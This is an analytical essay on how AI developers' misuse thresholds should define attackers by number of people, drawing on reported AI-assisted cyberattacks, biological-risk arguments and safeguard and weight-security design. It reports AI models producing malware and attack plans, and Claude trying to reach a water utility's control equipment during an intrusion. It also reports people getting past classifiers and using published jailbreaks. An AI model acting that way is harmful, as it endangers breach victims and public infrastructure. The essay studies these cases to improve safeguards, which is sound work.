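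Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) shows how AI can make it hard to judge how many people made a piece of malware. VoidLink is sophisticated malware that at first looked like the work of a larger, advanced group. Leaked planning documents describing three teams and more than 30 weeks of work seemed to confirm this. But the researchers found that an AI model had written the plans, and that the malware was working, with more than 88,000 lines of code, about a week after the project began. They concluded that one person had probably directed it.

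Anyone who had only the plans would have concluded that three teams built the malware. The developer accidentally exposed the project's files, which is how Check Point Research learned that the teams never existed. Check Point Research notes that other malware may have been made the same way without leaving such evidence. The new estimate of one person is also an inference, because the files can show that AI wrote the code quickly but can't rule out a colleague who helped with testing or paid the bills. The developer also seems to have been experienced, so the case provides little evidence about novices.

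Estimates of the number of people can also vary between accounts of the same attack. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody broke into nine Mexican government organizations and stole a vast number of citizens' records. Gambit Security, a start-up, investigated:

- VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* attributes the attack to a single person or group, and refers to "one operator", on the basis of Gambit's April report. But it also mentions an earlier news story in which Gambit described a small group, probably of fewer than five people.
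- Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* also relies on Gambit and describes "a small group of individuals".
- Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, based partly on the attackers' own exposed data, leaves it at a Spanish-speaking "individual or group".

The work per person is four times greater if one person carried out the operation than if four people did. The number of people could also determine whether the case fits a description such as OpenAI's "small organizations", which may not cover a lone hacker.

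News stories can also understate the number of people involved. CyberScoop attributes the Chinese operation to "two Chinese undergraduates", whereas Anthropic identified two undergraduates among several operators. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) was more careful with the Amazon case, describing a small group "or possibly just one person".

The ambiguous word "actor" causes part of the confusion. Anthropic uses it in the singular for the Russian espionage operation, even though it had more than one operator.

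The number of accounts doesn't reliably show how many people are involved in an operation. One Claude account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Two Iranian security units used 16 accounts between them. An accomplice who sells stolen data but never uses Claude would not appear in Anthropic's records.

Even a correct count of the people behind an operation can be misleading, because it leaves out the support they have. Anthropic describes a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant, who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. AI may have replaced a team of engineers, but someone without government backing could hardly have connected the same software to every mobile network in the country.

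### The imagined team

Saying that AI replaced a team also requires an estimate of how large the team would have been. Anthropic refers to "many skilled operators", but neither Anthropic nor AWS gives a number.

The amount of work that AI does is an upper limit on the human labor it saves, and may be far higher than the actual saving. In the Mexican case, the attackers used an OpenAI model to turn data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports. If a human analyst needed two hours for each report, the whole set would take 5,194 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. But attackers without AI would probably not have written that many reports. They might have looked through only the most promising files, perhaps without losing much.

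Existing tools had also removed some of the labor before AI arrived. Anthropic notes that criminals already used automated scans to find weak systems on the internet, and the attackers in the Amazon case relied on tools that other people had published. A fair baseline would be a lone hacker with ordinary automation, who could reach far more victims than one working by hand.

### Missing cases and missing failures

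Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It also sees only how people use its own models. The attackers in the Amazon and Mexican cases each used more than one AI service, so no single provider could see the whole of either operation. Nobody routinely monitors people who run freely downloadable models on their own computers.

Cases often become public because the attackers were careless. AWS, Check Point Research, Gambit and Trend Micro all relied on material that attackers had left exposed online. A careful person working alone is the least likely to appear in such records, so the published cases may undercount lone attackers.

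Published cases also leave out most failures, which makes AI look more effective than it is. Suppose 20 lone hackers carry out large attacks with AI. Their success rate is 20% if 100 people tried and 0.2% if 10,000 did, but published cases don't show how many tried. Investigators learn of a few failures when they can read the attackers' own files. Trend Micro found that some of the intrusions in the two Latin American campaigns it investigated failed because the AI could not find a way further into a well-protected network. In the Mexican campaign, the attackers also had to supervise the AI and interrupted it when it went off course.

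Security firms have a commercial interest in alarming findings. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit first released its research alongside an announcement of $61 million in funding. Mexican authorities had not publicly confirmed the attack by March. But Trend Micro, which had been tracking the same campaign separately, found evidence that the attackers compromised six government bodies in about nine days. Its findings are good corroboration that the breaches happened and that AI helped, but they don't show how many people were responsible.

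The record is also slightly out of date. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse Anthropic describes involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Attackers who got past the safeguards on those models could probably do more.

### Why cyber work may come before biology

An AI agent can do the work of most cyberattacks directly because that work takes place on computers. Laboratory work in biology still has to be done by a person, and AI did not clearly help novices with the core tasks in the Active Site trial.

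Software also gives quick feedback. A program that doesn't work usually fails within seconds, so an agent can correct it and retry many times a day, while a failed experiment may waste weeks. The AI's mistakes are therefore much less of a problem for someone with no expert colleague to catch them.

Hackers can also attack many targets. If an attack has a 5% chance of working on any one organization, a hacker who tries it on 42 has about an 88% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.95⁴²), assuming the results are independent. The French-speaking attacker failed to break into as many as 28 targets but still caused great harm. By contrast, a weapons project with a 5% chance of success usually fails, perhaps after a year of work.

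The five biological cases that Anthropic published alongside the hacking cases are consistent with this contrast. All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. One research group probably had virus samples already, and Anthropic judged Claude's help to be mainly clerical. In another case, a user drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, for work at a laboratory that already had high-containment facilities. AI saved these scientists desk work, but none of the cases shows an outsider using AI to replace a laboratory team.

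The difference could have other causes. Anthropic blocks more biological requests, and its safeguards had confined the first group to its weakest models. Stealing data is also profitable, so many more people attempt it than try to make a biological weapon. The lack of lone biological attackers in the records is therefore only weak evidence that AI couldn't help one.

Cyberattacks are harder to carry out alone when they have to cause physical damage. During the Mexican campaign, the attackers broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, found that they had shown no real knowledge of industrial systems. Claude recognized a possible route to the equipment that runs the water supply and tried to get through, as a specialist colleague might have done. The attempt failed, and Dragos found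 no sign that the attackers reached the equipment.

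## Whether thresholds should name a lone person, a small team or an organization

Developers could remove much of the ambiguity in their thresholds by naming one kind of actor, whether a lone person, a small team or an organization. They could instead leave out the number of people and describe only resources. Each of these four options has a serious argument in its favor. The best choice may differ between cyberattacks, which one person with AI can already carry out on a large scale, and biological weapons, where nobody has documented such a case.

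### The lone person

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI could remove a barrier that has so far kept individuals from killing very large numbers of people. In his view, mass killing takes both ability and motive. Someone able to release a plague is unlikely to want to, because that person probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who does want to kill usually lacks the skill and discipline. AI could give the loner a virologist's ability without the career and temperament that usually come with it. Amodei suspects many such people exist and concludes that one of them will eventually act.

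A lone person is also harder to detect, which strengthens the argument, because there is no accomplice who might talk. Amodei adds that skilled lone attackers are hard to catch, and cites Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. But he attributes the difficulty of catching them to their intelligence, which the loner in his argument would have to get from a model.

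Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people who would gain most from AI may never use it this way. The work would take months of patience that most disturbed people don't have. A biological attack might also infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and doesn't fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. He replies that motives can change, that ideological terrorists can be very patient, and that the wrong motive "only has to materialize once".

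The reply makes a strong case for caution but a weaker one about how many people a threshold should cover. Amodei's example of patient terrorists is the September 11 hijackers, who were 19 men with an organization behind them. If one success is enough for a catastrophe, a team's success is enough too. His argument is a good reason to include lone people in a threshold, but not to leave out teams and organizations.

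It also depends on how likely each person is to carry out a successful attack, which nobody knows. Amodei expects the risk to add up "across millions of people and a few years". If each of a million people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out a successful attack, the chance of at least one in three years would be about 95%. With a one-in-100-million chance each, it would be about 3%.

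### The small team

One argument for naming a small team is that it is the smallest actor with a realistic chance of building a catastrophic weapon. The work takes more skills and more hours than almost any novice has. A model can supply some of them, but people still have to do the physical work and recognize bad advice. A few friends might manage this between them, and they can come together almost anywhere without an institution.

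OpenAI found a similar shortage of combined skills when it tested its own safeguards. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) reports that most experts at breaking a model's protections can't judge whether its biological answers are dangerous, while most biologists have no experience breaking protections. OpenAI paired the two for its most sophisticated tests. An attacker may also need both skills, although a lone biologist could use a jailbreak that someone else had published.

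However, the realistic minimum changes as models improve. In one version of the earlier calculation, a good AI reduced the best team size from four to two. If a threshold referred to teams of three, a model that made two of the three unnecessary might not cross it. Supporters can fix this by writing "up to three people", which includes a lone person. The developer would then have to check each size, because a model can give one person a lot of uplift and three people very little.

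### The organization

Aum Shinrikyo and the state weapons programs had money, buildings and staff that a small team could not match. An organization can also survive the loss of a member and keep funding a project through years of failure. If an organization lacks only one thing it needs and a model supplies it, the organization could do more harm than any lone person could.

Amodei worries more about large, established actors than about individuals, mainly because they could use AI to seize or keep power. He points out that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. With AI, a government might need far fewer people to carry out its orders. A threshold that identified organizations by size could therefore miss one way AI makes them more dangerous.

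Critics can reply that an organization can already hire people to provide most of the help a model offers. In 2025, Anthropic applied similar reasoning to the security of its model weights. It left the best-resourced attackers out of its ASL-3 security standard because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. But some experts are hard to hire even with plenty of money, and Aum, though wealthy, lacked the right biologist. Naming an organization, or at least a rich team, therefore makes sense when the missing expertise is very rare, as in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

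A threshold written for organizations makes less sense as the only threshold. A model that could teach a novice a year's worth of laboratory basics would add almost nothing to an institute with 50 scientists, so it could help thousands of individuals without crossing that threshold.

### No number at all

The case for wording like Google's, which describes resources but not the number of people, is that money or AI can replace much of what extra people contribute. RAND's planning experiment partly supports this, since cells of the same size produced plans of very different quality.

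However, a description of resources leaves out the risk of betrayal, which depends on how many people know about the plot. It also doesn't specify how many people an evaluator should test. Supporters can answer that developers could count labor as a resource and measure it in person-months, but that would specify how much work an actor can do, not how the actor is organized. Twelve person-months could be one person working for a year or twelve people working for a month. The group of twelve has more skills, but also eleven more people who might go to the police. Even a threshold based on resources therefore needs a range for the number of people.

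### A sum that connects the arguments

These positions mostly emphasize different parts of the same sum. For each type of actor, expected harm is

*N* × *r* × *p* × *s*,

where *N* is the number of actors of that type, *r* is the share of them who attempt an attack, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *s* is the harm done by a success. Adding up the results for lone people, small teams and organizations gives the total. The case for the lone person rests mainly on a large *N*, the case for the small team on a higher *p*, and the case for the organization on a high *p* and a high *s*.

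Replacing *p* with the gain in the chance of success gives an estimate of the harm a model adds, as long as the other terms stay the same. In the earlier calculation, a mediocre AI raised the chance of success by 0.094 for a lone person and by 0.154 for a team of three. Suppose 1,000 lone people and 10 three-person teams might attempt an attack.

| Lone people who attempt | Teams that attempt | Extra successes by lone people | Extra successes by teams |
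|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 94 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.4 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.94 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.094 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.094 | 0.154 |

With the mediocre AI, if everyone attempts an attack, lone people account for about 61 times as many extra successes as teams, even though each team gains more. If all ten teams attempt one, lone people account for more of the extra successes only when at least 17 of the 1,000 attempt one too. With an AI as good as a human specialist, the gain is 0.403 for a lone person and 0.307 for a team, and that minimum falls from 17 to 8. But if a team's attack would do ten times as much harm as a lone person's, at least 164 lone people would have to attempt one with the mediocre AI to account for more of the extra harm than the teams.

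Multiplying averages can mislead when ability and motive are linked, and that link is central to Amodei's argument. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 lone people are skilled and have a 50% chance of success, but only one in 1,000 of them would attempt an attack. The other 900 have no chance of success, but one in 50 of them would attempt an attack. Expected successes are 0.05, all from the skilled people. If AI gives the unskilled people a 10% chance, they add 1.8 expected successes, and the total rises to 1.85, which is 37 times as high.

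AI may also change how many people attempt an attack. Suppose that one of the 1,000 lone people would attempt an attack without AI, with a 0.64% chance of success, and that ten would with AI, each with a 10% chance. Expected successes would rise from 0.0064 to 1. An experiment that measured only success rates would capture less than a tenth of that increase.

People might also leave their teams to work alone. Under the same formula, and leaving aside the risk of discovery, ten teams of three with the mediocre AI would have 2.56 successes on average, while the same 30 people working alone with it would have 3. Without AI, splitting up would reduce their average from about 1 success to 0.2. So the number of actors of each type isn't fixed, and a threshold that covered only teams could have few or no teams left to cover as models improved.

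The attempt rate is probably the hardest term to estimate. When Google judges whether its safeguards are strong enough, it may consider how often related events have happened in the past, and accept weaker safeguards if few people seem likely to attempt misuse. This is reasonable for crimes that people already know how to commit. For weapons, the historical record comes from a time when most unskilled people would have failed and many presumably knew it, so it may understate how many would try with a capable model.

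The severity term needs a definition too. A team member at GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, notes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm in its two levels for these weapons. An outsider therefore can't tell which level a lone person's smaller attack would fall under.

### Whom to test

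A developer whose threshold names a lone novice can test individuals, as OpenAI planned to do in laboratory studies of novices on harmless tasks. Testing groups takes many more participants for the same number of results, and testing organizations would also take experts. A developer might therefore prefer to name a lone person because the test costs less. Tests of individuals can still be useful if the developer discloses what they leave out and also tests a few teams.

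### Safeguards and work split between people

The unit can change between a threshold and its safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) quotes the known-weapons threshold, which refers to "individuals or groups", but defines the safeguards' task as blocking the most likely ways AI could help "individuals". It assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

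If five people share that work, each account may show only a fifth of the activity. This matters little for a classifier that blocks dangerous answers one at a time, but more for monitoring that looks for a pattern over several weeks. It also matters more for bans, since banning one member leaves the other four. But more accounts give the developer more chances to notice something. If each account had an independent 20% chance of arousing suspicion, the chance of at least one alert would be 67%.

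Developers need to connect related accounts even if a threshold names only lone people, because one person can open several. But the accounts of five conspirators are harder to connect, because they may share nothing the developer can see, whereas one person's accounts are likely to share a device or a payment method. Looking for links between different people's conversations is also more intrusive, and a developer could justify it more easily if its threshold explicitly covered teams.

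A larger group is also more likely to include someone who can get around the safeguards. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier set of classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight, taking 50 hours on average. A person picked at random from the 339 therefore had about a 1.2% chance of being one of those four, while a random group of five had about a 6% chance of including at least one. A published jailbreak would largely remove a group's advantage, because everyone could use it. Anthropic considered published jailbreaks the most important threat, which fits its picture of many separate attackers.

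Teams of experts and novices are a problem for safeguards that try to help experts but not novices. By default, OpenAI trains its models to give the public high-level biological information that is useful to experts, but to leave out the detail a novice would need. An expert on the team could supply some of that detail. OpenAI also plans to give vetted institutions fuller access, which means trusting people based on the organization they belong to. But vetting the institution is not enough, because an attacker can work alone inside a reputable one, as Bruce Ivins did if the FBI was right about him.

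### How strongly to protect the weights

The actor that a threshold names also affects how much a developer spends on protecting its model weights. In 2025, Anthropic paired its threshold for individuals and groups with protection against most non-state thieves. It expected its threshold for state programs to require a higher standard, meant to stop state-level thieves. Such protection is expensive. RAND expects the two highest security levels for AI research secrets to change how organizations work, and thinks some of the measures might need government help.

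When Anthropic excluded some insiders from its standard that year, it said that its threat model for known weapons involved large numbers of users, and that the few employees who could steal the weights would not significantly change the risk. Google also expects the actors who would gain most from its model to pose a minor threat to the weights. Its benchmark for a serious threat is a category RAND uses for well-resourced criminal groups. Google still recommends some extra protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

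Both arguments work if the thief is also the person who uses the model, but they are weaker if the thief publishes it. An insider who kept the weights would add one actor to the sum, but releasing them would give all 1,000 lone people a model without safeguards. Anthropic considered this case and thought it unlikely, partly because the thief would have to make the model widely available before the company noticed and shut it down. But recovering every copy of the weights would be harder than shutting down a website. A threshold that names lone people can therefore still justify strong security.

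### RAND's attacker categories

Security researchers already use definitions that specify numbers of people. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts operations to steal a model into five categories of "operational capacity", and RAND reprinted the definitions in its 2026 study of AI research secrets.

| Category | People | Skill | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
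| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 | Experience in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 | Years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

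The definitions also cover the infrastructure and access attackers start with. RAND treats each category's title as an example and its definition as binding, so a loose paraphrase of the title would not change who belongs in the category. RAND acknowledges that placing attackers on a single scale is a simplification, because they differ in several ways at once.

RAND's categories cover operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" one run by a stated number of people. This wording works well for AI, because it places one person whose agents do the work of ten professionals in category 3. The category also includes a single disgruntled employee with access to the weights, whom RAND groups with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment.

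The scale is too coarse to copy into a misuse threshold. It jumps from one person to ten, so a team of three and a team of eight could both fall in category 3. For biological weapons, much of the disagreement is about groups between those two sizes.

### A more exact definition for misuse

A developer could write a similar definition for the people who might misuse its model. The numbers below are only examples.

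| Element | Example | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| People | One to five people who know the purpose | Report only the size with the smallest uplift |
| Skill | No member has more than an undergraduate degree in a relevant field | Choose participants far below the limit |
| Labor | Up to 60 person-months within one year | Test for two days and assume that more time wouldn't help |
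| Money | Up to $100,000, including the cost of AI | Give participants one chat window and no agents |
| Recruiting | The actor may hire outsiders who don't know the purpose | Assume that hiring is easy without the model, so that the model seems to add little |

The definition would also need a rule for combining results from different team sizes. In the earlier calculation, a mediocre AI added about 9, 13, 15 and 0 percentage points for actors of one, two, three and four people. The average is 9.5, so a developer that required an average gain of ten points could conclude that its model fell short, even though pairs and teams of three both gained more than ten. Using the largest gain instead of the average would prevent this. Similarly, RAND rates how feasible an attack is for a category of actors based on the actor in that category who is best at it.

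Skill is harder to define than money or time. A limit based on degrees would count a self-taught programmer as a novice, and it would not distinguish five graduates in the same subject from five graduates in different subjects. The definition could require tests of both kinds of group, or state which mix of subjects the developer considers most dangerous.

The developer could treat the definition as the minimum it must test and agree to consider any other evidence too, so that it doesn't use a limit of five as an excuse to ignore evidence about teams of six.

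The numbers would go out of date, perhaps quickly. As AI agents improve, a person-month produces more work each year, and $100,000 buys more agents. RAND's "ten professionals" are also ambiguous, because the definition doesn't specify which AI tools they have. If they have the latest ones, the standard rises with every new model. A misuse definition should specify the year of the tools in its baseline and the date of its next review. In 2025, Anthropic committed to watching for significant changes in the number of potential threat actors and in how long they would need the model. It also committed to acting within 30 days if a change could seriously weaken its case for its safeguards. It could review the number of people in each actor in the same way.
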